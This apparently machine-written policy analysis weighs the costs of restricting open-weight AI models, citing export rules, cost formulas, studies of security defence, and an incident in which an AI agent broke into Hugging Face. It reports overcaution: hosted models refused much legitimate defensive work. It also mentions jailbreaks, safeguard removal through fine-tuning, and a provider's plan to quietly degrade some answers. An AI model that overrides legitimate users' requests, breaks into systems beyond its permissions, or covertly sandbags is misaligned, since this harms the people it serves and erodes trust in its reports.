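# The costs of restricting open model weights: lawful use, national competitiveness and public adaptation

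## What restricting open weights means, and how its cost is counted

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Meta's language model Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion are well-known early examples. The alternative is a hosted model, whose provider keeps the weights and lets users reach it only through an app or an application programming interface (API), the channel through which other software sends it requests.

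Publishing a model's weights lets a hospital or a small firm run a capable model on its own machines. It also gives the model to people who want to write malware or make sexual images of someone they know, and nobody can take it back. Governments have therefore considered restricting open weights, and some developers have decided not to publish theirs. A restriction here means any rule or decision that stops or delays the publication of weights, or their use after publication.

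Critics argue that restricting open weights does more harm than its supporters admit. Lawful users lose a tool. Countries that keep publishing weights gain users and influence at the expense of those that stop. A public that never encounters a capability may be slow to learn how to protect itself from it. The size of these harms depends on which restriction a government picks, what lawful users would switch to, and whether misusers would obey.

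### What the holder of the weights can do

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by running it through billions of stored numbers, which are set during training. Anyone with those numbers, some fairly standard code and a large enough computer can run the model.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can change the model. Fine-tuning continues the training for a while on new data, such as text in a language that the original data barely covered. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine, pruning deletes weights that contribute little, and merging combines several models into one. All of this costs much less than training from scratch. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by 25 researchers, puts the cost of training the Llama 2 family at around $6 million,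 based on 3.3 million hours of graphics-chip time at $1.80 an hour. A university department that could not pay that much can still adapt the finished model.

Holders also choose where the model runs. A bank or a clinic can keep it on its own servers and send no client's data to anyone. Holders can inspect the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer, while a typical API customer sees only the output. They can also keep using the same version for as long as they like. Providers of hosted models regularly retire old versions, which Kapoor and colleagues say makes it hard for scientists to repeat one another's experiments. Microsoft (2026) made a similar commercial argument in an August letter, saying that customers do not want to be locked in to a single provider. Microsoft has an interest in this argument because it rents out the computers on which many of those customers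 would run open models.

Some of these differences are matters of degree. By January 2024 OpenAI let customers fine-tune its hosted GPT-3.5, but OpenAI chose the method and set the price. Privacy, inspection and permanence are harder to get through an API, at least on terms the customer controls.

The same freedom lets people with bad intentions fine-tune a model until its safeguards disappear and then share the altered copy. Users can also get past a hosted model's safeguards by "jailbreaking" it with cleverly worded requests, but the provider sees the traffic, can screen it and can close accounts. According to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to President Biden by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), those countermeasures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

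"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Under the definition Kapoor and colleagues use, a developer must make the weights widely available but may keep the training data and code secret and forbid certain uses in the licence. Developers can also be partly open in other ways, by showing weights only to selected researchers, or by publishing an early version of a model and selling access to a better one.

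### Why nobody can recall a release

Once a model's weights are published, anyone who has downloaded them can keep and share them, even if the distribution site deletes its copy. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Licence terms do little to stop people who mean harm. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights were soon available to anyone who looked for them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, starts from the fact that released weights cannot be recalled and lists this first among the problems that existing rules fail to handle.

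Hosted models are different because the developer can shut them off. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer in the world. This blunt response hurt customers, but a developer that had published its weights could not have disabled the models.

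Other parties still have some control over a model after its weights are published. Very large models need data-centre hardware, which most people rent, so NTIA judged legal tools such as takedown requests more promising against large or heavily used models. Such requests cannot reach an image generator that runs on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies hosting open models for others know which models they serve and could agree with developers to watch for abuse.

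### Forms of restriction

People who argue about "restricting open weights" often have different measures in mind, and the measures differ a good deal in whom they burden.

The most direct restriction is a ban on publishing weights, or a requirement that developers obtain a licence first. Softer restrictions include staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step and watches for trouble at each step. Structured access gives different people different permissions, such as running a model without being able to retrain it. Vetted access gives a capability only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked.

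A required test before release is milder than a licence if the model passes, because the cost is that of publishing some weeks or months late. If the model fails, the test works as a ban. The expense of testing will also burden a small developer more than a large one.

Export controls, which require a government licence before an item goes abroad, suit objects that pass through customs. Anyone in any country can download a published file, so a control on exporting open weights amounts to a control on publishing them, unless the publisher checks each downloader's identity. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, objects mainly that such checks would destroy "the core of open access" and do little about misuse at home.

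Other measures leave the file on the internet and restrict the people who use it. A government can blacklist a developer, so that domestic firms may not do business with it. It can bar its own agencies from using a model, which affects almost only civil servants and contractors. It can also forbid cloud companies to host the model, which affects many more people, because small firms and criminals who rent their computers all lose access. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, US officials floated restrictions of this general kind on Chinese open models in 2026.

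Finally, a developer may decide to keep its weights private without any law requiring it, and may have commercial reasons as well as safety reasons. A researcher who needed the weights loses as much as under a ban. But the decision binds only that company, and a competitor can publish a similar model the following month.

### The official starting point

The fullest official US assessment of these options is still the one that NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, published in July 2024. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had told the department to study models with widely available weights, and NTIA collected 332 public comments before writing its report. The order limited the study to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights) that could pose a serious danger, for example by helping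 a non-expert make a biological weapon. Many popular open models were too small to meet this definition.

NTIA set out three options. The government could restrict the availability of weights, monitor the models and build the capacity to respond, or accept openness and perhaps promote it with subsidies and purchasing rules.

Under the first option, the agency listed the benefits that supporters claim, chiefly that restrictions would make it harder for people to build weapons and for rival states to build on American models. It then listed the costs. Outsiders would see less of how advanced models work, and research would slow, including research into safety, security and bias. Investment and talent might move to more permissive countries, rivals might grow stronger, and the United States and its allies might have less say over how particular models spread. The risks would persist despite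 US restrictions if other countries with capable developers did not adopt similar rules. Some commenters added that the US Constitution protects the publication of weights as speech, as some courts have held for open-source software.

None of the effects on that list is quantified. NTIA said that the size of each depends on the type and extent of the restriction, and that a rule aimed at particular kinds of model might do less harm than a sweeping one. This is a plausible but hedged judgement, though people sometimes quote it as a finding. The agency also warned that a rule that relies on specific benchmarks or is carelessly scoped can miss the danger. Its example is fake sexual imagery, which people make with models far below the size threshold in the executive order.

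The agency recommended the second option. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently, so the government should collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crosses them. A ban would have cut off the supply of evidence about whether a ban was necessary. The report concedes that monitoring also has costs, since companies must disclose information and the government must hire people who understand it.

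As part of its plan, NTIA wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's appearance in the leading hosted models and its appearance in an open one. The agency expected this lag to last months or years. The lag matters for any proposed restriction because a rule can keep a capability out of open models only during that time.

### Export category 4E091

Six months later, the Commerce Department took a more forceful step. In January 2025, a week before the change of administration, its Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs US export controls, issued a Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the framework dealt with chips, but it also created category 4E091 to control model weights. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, calls these the first export controls on AI models.

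The category covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the law firm Perkins Coie. According to AGORA's archived copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), US jurisdiction extended to weights made outside the United States if the facility that made them ran on controlled chips, and a fine-tuned or quantized version counted as the same kind of item. BIS also warned cloud companies that training such a model for a customer based outside a short list of countries created "a substantial risk" that the weights would be exported without a licence, because weights are digital. Companies from the listed countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely.

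Published weights fell outside the category. The bureau's official summary refers to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", and Akin, another law firm, also reads the rule as not controlling freely available weights in its client note *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). ArentFox Schiff notes that the rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than the most advanced published model. Each stronger open release would therefore have raised the threshold for controlling closed models.

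This makes sense, since a licence requirement on a closed model achieves little when foreigners can download a stronger one for free. But it had an odd side effect. A company apparently needed no licence to release a very large model to the whole world, but if it kept the same model secret, it needed one to send it to its own office in many countries. 4E091 left out open weights, which complicates citing it as a precedent for restricting them.

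Exporters never had to comply with the rule, because the new administration dropped it in May 2025, before the May 15 compliance date. According to a note in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau told its enforcement officers not to enforce the rule and promised to formally rescind and replace it. The most ambitious control that Washington has written for model weights therefore produced no data on what such a control costs.

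### Marginal analysis

The cost of a restriction is what people lose compared with the same world without it. Both worlds contain hosted models, search engines, older open models that people have already downloaded, and foreign developers who publish what they like. Opponents and supporters of restriction both tend to compare with a world without AI, which is the wrong baseline. For example, an opponent might count everything hospitals gain from language models as a cost of a ban, although most hospitals would carry on with a hosted model, and a supporter might count all the fraud that criminals commit with AI as its benefit.

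In this debate, the practice of asking how much risk open models add comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who borrowed it from threat modelling in computer security. Their test for this marginal risk has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes how much of the harm already happens without open models, describes the existing defences, gives evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily society could defend against the addition, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six may be right about the danger, but they did not show that open weights increased it.

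In one of their examples, automated search for software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. In another, fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable because a fine-tuned open model can depict a specific person, needs no skill to use, and has already done clearly documented harm. Both judgments date from February 2024. The first assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models do not give attackers the advantage, and models have become much more capable since then.

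NTIA adopted the idea of marginal effects and applied it to benefits as well as risks. It counts an effect as marginal if it is larger for open models than for closed ones, larger than for other technologies, and additional to the effects of models already published. The last condition is needed because published weights cannot be recalled. If a model has been downloadable for a year, a rule against publishing an equivalent one changes very little.

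A weakness of this approach is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten releases that each add a little danger can pass the test individually even if their combined danger would fail it. NTIA recognized this problem, saying that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. The remedy is to assess a policy over a series of releases, which is harder because it requires forecasting what other developers would have published in the meantime.

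### The formula for lawful use

Kapoor and colleagues say openly that their framework has no term for the opportunity cost of *not* releasing a model. A simple product can fill the gap for lawful use, meaning use that breaks no law and that the restriction was not meant to stop:

> cost in lawful use = annual value × share of users cut off × (1 − substitution) × years

Annual value is what the lawful uses of the affected models are worth in a year. The share of users cut off is below one if the rule has exemptions or offers vetted access. Substitution is the fraction of a use's value that people recover by switching to a hosted model, an older open model or a method without AI. The number of years is the time until the rule lapses or an equally good model becomes available by another route.

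In a purely illustrative case, lawful use is worth $10 billion a year, a restriction cuts off 90% of users, they recover 70% of the value by switching, and the restriction delays publication by six months. The cost is $10 billion × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = $1.35 billion. If users recover 90% instead, a change of only 20 percentage points, the cost falls by two-thirds to $0.45 billion, because the share they fail to recover drops from 0.3 to 0.1.

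This makes substitution the main figure to debate. The estimated cost is small, even in a very large market, if hosted models are nearly as good for nearly everyone, and large if the weights are essential. Each assumption may be right for different users, so the choice of average matters. Suppose 95% of users can recover 95% of their value by switching, and the other 5%, who need the weights themselves, can recover only 10%. Averaged over users, substitution is about 0.91. But if that small group accounts for 40% of the total value, the average over dollars is 0.61. The cost in the example is then about $1.76 billion, roughly four times the $0.42 billion that a survey counting every user equally would give.

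The formula has no term for a weakened national industry or for defences that nobody builds because nobody has seen the threat. It also counts a year's delay as only a year's lost value, though delaying one research tool may delay the next one too.

### Harm averted, and leakage

A restriction exists to prevent harm, and the matching expression is:

> harm averted = annual harm × share of misusers covered × (1 − leakage) × years

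Annual harm is the marginal harm that people do with the open models, beyond what they would manage with hosted models and search engines. Leakage is the fraction of that harm that continues because misusers keep the restricted capability through a foreign model, a copy they downloaded earlier or evasion of the rule. If the annual harm is $5 billion, the rule covers 90% of misusers, leakage is 0.4 and the delay is six months, the restriction averts $1.35 billion of harm, which equals the first of the two costs. At a leakage of 0.8 it averts $0.45 billion, which is $0.9 billion less than that cost.

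When a rule covers the same share of both groups for the same time, those two terms cancel, and the question becomes how much harm there must be for each dollar of lawful value. The break-even figure is (1 − substitution) ÷ (1 − leakage):

| | Substitution 0.7 | Substitution 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Leakage 0.8 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

In the bottom left corner, the open models would have to cause $15 billion of marginal harm a year to justify restricting $10 billion of lawful use. In the top right, $1.7 billion would be enough.

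There are good reasons to expect more leakage than regulators hope for. A hospital will delete a model when its lawyers say it must, but a fraudster will keep using it. Kapoor and colleagues observe that limits on the use of published weights are "easy for malicious actors to ignore", and the same is true of many limits that governments might impose. Foreign supply is the larger worry. A second article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably fail to slow China and would send the world's users to Chinese models. One in Tech Policy Press adds that broader export controls may lead developers to move to friendlier jurisdictions and leave governments knowing less about where models go. Both arguments come from opponents of broad controls and are not backed by measurements.

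A foreign open model can reduce both the harm a restriction prevents and the burden it places on lawful users. A fraudster who switches to the foreign model counts as leakage, and an honest start-up that switches counts as substitution. If foreign models were perfect replacements for everyone, a national restriction would prevent no harm and place no burden on lawful users, and only the country's own developers would lose. A restriction works out badly for the country when misusers can easily switch to the foreign model but a defence contractor or a hospital is not allowed to.

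Supporters of restriction can reply, using the same formula, that some harms are rare but enormous. A disaster that would cost $5 trillion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year has an expected cost of $5 billion a year, the same as the steady harm in the example, even if nothing happens for decades. Leakage needs the same care as substitution. A rule that stops every amateur but no professional may cut the number of misusers by 95% and still leave most of the danger in place, if the danger comes from professionals. If it comes from amateurs who wouldn't persist in looking for another copy, a leaky rule could still prevent most of it.

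A restriction's effect depends as much on timing as on who the misusers are. Before anyone in the world has published weights with a given capability, misusers can get around a restriction only by stealing weights, training an equivalent model or tricking a hosted one. Once someone has, they can download the published weights.

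## Lawful uses that need the weights themselves

Restricting open weights most hurts lawful users who cannot easily switch to a hosted model. They may need to keep data on their own machines, run the model offline, rebuild it for an unusual task, keep a version unchanged, examine its internals, or use it for work that providers block. Hosted products meet each of these needs only in part, and some much better than others.

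### Private data and disconnected machines

Every request to a hosted model sends the text to the provider, which is a problem for anyone who has promised a client or a court not to send the material elsewhere. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, an article for the security training organization SANS, DeGrazia calls privacy probably one of the biggest reasons for digital investigators to run models locally. She teaches a course on how to do it.

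The nearest hosted substitute is a no-retention contract, under which the provider processes the data and keeps no copy. This is enough for many firms, and plenty of them already keep their email and accounts in someone else's data centre. But the customer still has to send its data to the provider, so the contract does not help where a rule forbids the transfer, and the customer has to trust the provider to delete the data. Such a contract can also make the customer ineligible for other services. In April 2026, Anthropic excluded organizations on no-retention terms from its *Cyber Use Case*, the form security workers used to request looser blocking.

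Some users need to run a model offline or inside a device to avoid delays and lost connections, as well as to keep data secret. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary that opposes restrictions, gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone. Sending data to the cloud and back may take a few tens of milliseconds, which nobody notices in a chat window but which Brookings considers too long for steering a vehicle. A provider can shorten the delay by putting its computers closer to the customer, but the drone would still lose access to the model if its connection failed, for example behind a mountain.

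A manufacturer could instead install a closed model on the drone, if a vendor were willing to license one. On-device use therefore requires a copy of some model's weights, but those weights need not be public. Most models that fit on a drone are also too small to fall under a rule with a size threshold like the one in NTIA's study.

### Adapting a model and keeping it fixed

Fine-tuning through an API is enough for a fair amount of ordinary adaptation, such as teaching a model a company's house style. But the adapted model stays on the provider's machines, so the customer cannot compress it, merge it with another model or move it to a cheaper supplier. The customer also loses the adapted model if the provider retires the base model.

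Brookings adds that anyone can build a "harness" around an open model, meaning the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, as Claude Code does for Anthropic's Claude. Independent firms also build harnesses around hosted models, which weakens this argument, but they have less freedom. For example, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security workers less restricted models. Under its October 2026 terms, a firm may use those models on its own code but may not yet build a product on them for its customers.

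Some users need a model that stays the same. *The safety penalty*, by Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, warns that unannounced updates to hosted models can change their behaviour in ways customers don't expect. The usual substitute is a dated version that the provider promises not to change, which works until the provider retires it or a government steps in, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

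A provider can also weaken a model for some users only. In June 2026 the software developer Simon Willison drew attention to an Anthropic plan for Fable 5 to silently give poorer help with certain questions about AI research, such as the design of chips for machine learning. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it withdrew the policy after an outcry among researchers (Willison 2026). Under the policy, a scientist comparing models would have had no way to tell whether her own requests were affected. Someone who holds the weights can at least be sure that the model has not changed from one week to the next.

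### Research that reads a model's internals

Interpretability research tries to explain why a model gives a particular answer. Researchers record the intermediate values the model computes, alter some of them, and observe how the answer changes. To do this, they need either the weights or a developer who will run the experiment for them. Much other safety research needs neither. For example, a team can measure how often models refuse a certain kind of request by sending such requests and counting the refusals.

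One study of refusals contains both sorts of question. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), most of them at the data company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 exchanges from a contest in which American college students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students used two hosted models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B. Counting refusals required only the models' replies. The researchers then found that refused requests resembled one another in meaning. On average, 32.7% of the ten requests most similar to a refused one were also refused, compared with 12.3% for other requests.

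They concluded that the models had learned to recognize a region of harmful-looking requests, but left open what that region represents. Anyone with suitable hardware can investigate this by examining Llama's weights. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and people they give access to can do the same for the other two models.

Instead of releasing weights, developers can offer outside researchers access to models they host, which they call researcher access. This can let researchers study the strongest closed models, which is an advantage over research limited to open weights. But the developer chooses the researchers and can refuse experiments it doesn't want. A second team that wants to check the results also needs permission.

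It is hard to say how much research a restriction would stop. Brookings calls open models invaluable for researchers but does not count the projects that depend on them. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because some researchers use open models only because they are free. Interpretability work would continue on the models already published, but it would fall further behind each year as hosted models gained abilities that the old open ones lack.

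### Work that hosted models refuse

Security defenders have to handle the attackers' material, and their questions often sound like an attacker's. Every request in the contest that Campbell and colleagues studied was legitimate, and the models still refused 12.2% of them. The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing unneeded ways into a computer) | 43.8% |
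| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. They refused students who explained that they had permission 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for those who didn't. When the researchers deleted the explanation from refused requests, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The researchers suspect that models treat a claim of permission as a trick because attackers make the same claim.

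The figures need some care because the models date from 2024 and the researchers counted vague advice as a refusal. They detected refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases. Llama, the open model, refused 6.6% of requests, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4o and 19.5% for Claude. The gap between the two hosted models is more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and Llama, so much of the problem seems to come from how cautious each developer chose to be. A provider can't make a hosted model work on a disconnected drone, but it could quickly loosen the model's filters.

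AI firms are wary of easing their safeguards because attackers have obtained help from hosted models by posing as defenders, as the reporters Soni and Singh explain. Government pressure is another reason. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed news of a jailbreak in Fable's cyber safeguards, and that the administration initially asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until it could offer assurances about its own cyber safeguards.

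Luta Security, a firm that opposed those controls, believes that every American model is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards. If so, rules meant to make hosted models safer also make them worse substitutes for open ones, and restricting open weights would hinder lawful users more than it would have before.

Complaints also arise in routine work. In *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the writer says he asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of his team's own open-source project. One stopped early, and the other tried to pass the job to a less capable model. Anthropic now lists finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code among the things its ordinary models can do.

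### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented case of lawful work moving from hosted models to an open one comes from Hugging Face, an American company that runs a large public library of models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent, a model that takes actions on computers by itself, broke into part of the company's systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally and had reduced their usual refusals for the test.

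Hugging Face's responders had a log of more than 17,000 events. They had to work out the order of events, list the credentials the agent had touched, extract traces that would help them recognize the intruder elsewhere, and separate real damage from decoys. At one minute per entry, one person would need more than 280 hours just to read the log.

The responders therefore gave the log to AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), they began with hosted models from commercial providers. The analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the intruder's data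 and the credentials mentioned in it stayed inside the company.

Hugging Face published a more detailed account on July 27, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). By then the investigators had recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into some 6,280 clusters. The account credits open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, with helping the team decode most of the agent's encrypted material. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes the passage at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

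Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the company also now named the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". This is milder than the company's first disclosure, in which it wrote that the hosted models "did not work", and it implies that some requests went through. Brookings quotes the company as saying that the safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one".

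Log analysis was the only task in the student contest that met no refusals, but it was the task on which Hugging Face's responders got stuck. This is probably because the students asked about routine records and used few alarming words, while Hugging Face's logs were full of live attack code. A general refusal rate for log analysis would have been a poor guide to what happened in July.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, according to Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, 27 days before the intrusion ended. A pre-release test that held the model back for a month would have left the responders without it. The responders used a version compressed by Nvidia, according to Brookings, so they also benefited from a third company's adaptation, one that a hosted model would not have allowed.

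Without GLM-5.2, the team would have tried something else, perhaps an older open model. The disclosure reports no test of an alternative, so nobody outside the team can tell how much of the saving came from GLM-5.2. Cisco Talos says that the switch after the refusals delayed the response, but the disclosure doesn't give the length of the delay.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, and added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models had let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". His company's business depends on open models, and before the incident he had already argued against restricting them.

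### Whether vetted access would have been enough

Supporters of restriction can answer that the responders needed permission, which a provider could have given without publishing weights. Such programmes already existed. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with identity checks for individual defenders. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Verified defenders met fewer refusals, while OpenAI still blocked activities such as credential theft and malware deployment, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

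Anthropic also had a verification programme. Its *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, as it stood the day after the disclosure, offered free applications for looser limits on Opus and Sonnet, but not on Fable.

The security chief Diana Kelley went too far when she said, in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, that no leading provider offered legitimate responders a verified way around the safeguards. Her complaint is fairer for a company already under attack, since OpenAI added Hugging Face to its verified-access programme only after the incident. The security researcher Graham Helton, in contrast, got into Anthropic's programme a few days after he applied, as he recounts in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*.

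Anthropic now aims to answer applications within seven business days. Under that target, a reply to an application sent on Monday, July 13, the day the intrusion ended, could have arrived as late as July 22, nearly a week after Hugging Face published its findings. Applicants must also attest to their security controls, which is difficult while an intruder is in the network.

If Hugging Face had enrolled in the spring, it could probably have done much of the analysis on hosted models. It would still have had to send the logs to an outside provider, and Anthropic's programme required customers to let Anthropic retain data. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials, so their exposure is less serious, but the logs may have held other sensitive material.

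Running one's own model also takes preparation, as the company's advice to have one ready implies, so it is fair to compare it with enrolling as a precaution. Enrolling is much cheaper than buying hardware and hiring people to run it, but Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw its approval, whereas nobody can withdraw a model file that has already been downloaded.

The programmes have improved since July. On August 10 OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted defenders, when many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI now has two tiers. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that Daybreak Blue covers malware analysis and incident response, which Hugging Face needed. Daybreak Red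 covers more closely supervised work, such as simulated attacks on a client's systems.

Anthropic's October terms have three tiers, all of which include its most capable models. Individuals on a paid plan can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, so Luta Security's prediction that most defenders would never qualify for Mythos now looks less likely to hold. Some customers will now be able to combine the programme with no-retention terms, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations store the monitored data in cloud systems they control.

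Anthropic still turns some applicants away. It may reject an organization that it cannot identify, or one in a country where the authorities could compel access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the top tier. A legitimate security team may have no hosted option because of its country, and an open model then has no close substitute.

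### What attackers get from the same model

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 publicly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that, in evaluations by the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep, the model matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, at roughly half the running cost. Security researchers told Axios that this would make automated hacking cheaper. Cisco Talos says state-backed groups moved to models they ran themselves after providers banned them from hosted ones.

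Hugging Face hosts many models that people have altered to remove their safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 labelled this way in July, the month of the break-in. The count is based on labels rather than tests, so we cannot tell from it how many of the models would help a competent attacker.

The July incident is poor evidence about misuse of open weights because the attacker did not use any. Hugging Face at first thought that a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one might be responsible, but the attacker was a group of closed models running at their own developer, with their refusals turned down for a test. The case shows one large benefit to a defender, but not how many attacks GLM-5.2 has made possible.

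The incident does give some idea of whom each kind of restriction would affect. An American ban on publishing weights would not have covered GLM-5.2, which is Chinese. A ban on using Chinese models would have constrained Hugging Face, but a criminal would have ignored it. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that such a ban would have left the company with only the American hosted models that had failed it. That overstates the loss, since American and French developers had also released open models, though perhaps none as good for the purpose.

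### How many others could have done the same

Hugging Face is an unusual victim because its business is hosting open models, so it had the expertise to switch to one at short notice. Cisco Talos points out that most organizations lack that expertise. Running a top model privately can mean waiting months for graphics chips and hiring specialists. A security team that could never have used GLM-5.2 would lose nothing directly if the model became unavailable.

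Cisco Talos describes ways to lower that barrier. A firm can pay a cloud company to run an open model on dedicated machines without the developer's refusals, but such machines are often scarce, and the refusals may return on shared ones. It can also keep a hosted model for daily work and send only the refused requests to a smaller model of its own. An industry could pay jointly for one shared model. Talos calls this its most speculative idea, partly because every member would need the model at once during a sector-wide attack. DeGrazia also advises investigators against relying on local models alone. All of these arrangements depend on someone having published a capable model, so a restriction would affect even firms that have never downloaded one.

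A small hospital can also benefit from an open model without owning any graphics chips if the incident responders it hires use one. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a competing arrangement that the company is building, in which approved security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks use its cyber models on their customers' behalf without giving those customers access. The hospital may notice little difference between the two unless an investigation involves patient records that it is not allowed to send to an outside provider.

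## How much lawful use is at stake

Most companies that use open-weight models use them for routine work, such as answering customers or writing code, and a hosted model could do much of it at a higher price. If open weights were restricted, these companies would mainly face higher prices and the trouble of switching. Economists have estimated the price difference. In 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives asked three large companies about their use of open models and how they might replace them.

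### What open models saved users in 2025

The most detailed estimate comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). It uses data from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests from customers' software to hundreds of open and closed models through a single interface. Nagle and Yue recorded each model's price and how many tokens (pieces of text, roughly a word each) it processed per day from May to September 2025, then matched the models with their scores on standard tests. OpenRouter carries just under 1% of the market they studied. Nagle holds posts at MIT and the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

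Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue, even though over the summer they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23, or 87% less. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In the first half of 2025, open models took an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed model on that test, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

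Open models are cheap mainly because anyone with enough computers can sell access to them. Sixteen companies offered the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter and competed on price and speed, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

Nagle and Yue then estimated what users would save by choosing models only on price and test scores. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that scored higher and cost less, and calculated the effect of moving all the closed model's users to it. Qwen 235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both science questions and coding at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Across all such pairs, switching would have cut OpenRouter's revenue by a median of 70.6%. Applied to a $35.1 billion market,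 that reduction would have saved users $24.8 billion in 2025. Other assumptions about the size of the market and the choice of replacement give estimates from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

The $24.8 billion is money that users could have saved and didn't, so it doesn't measure the cost of a ban. A ban would take away only their chance to save it later. How much that chance is worth depends on why they were still paying for closed models. Nagle and Yue list possible reasons, including the effort of rewriting software for a different model, the wish for an established supplier to hold responsible, security worries about foreign models, and ignorance of the alternatives. Test scores may also miss qualities that businesses care about, such as reliability. If that is the main reason, much of the saving was never available. If the main reason is ignorance, users may well claim the saving over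 the next few years, and a ban would cost more each year.

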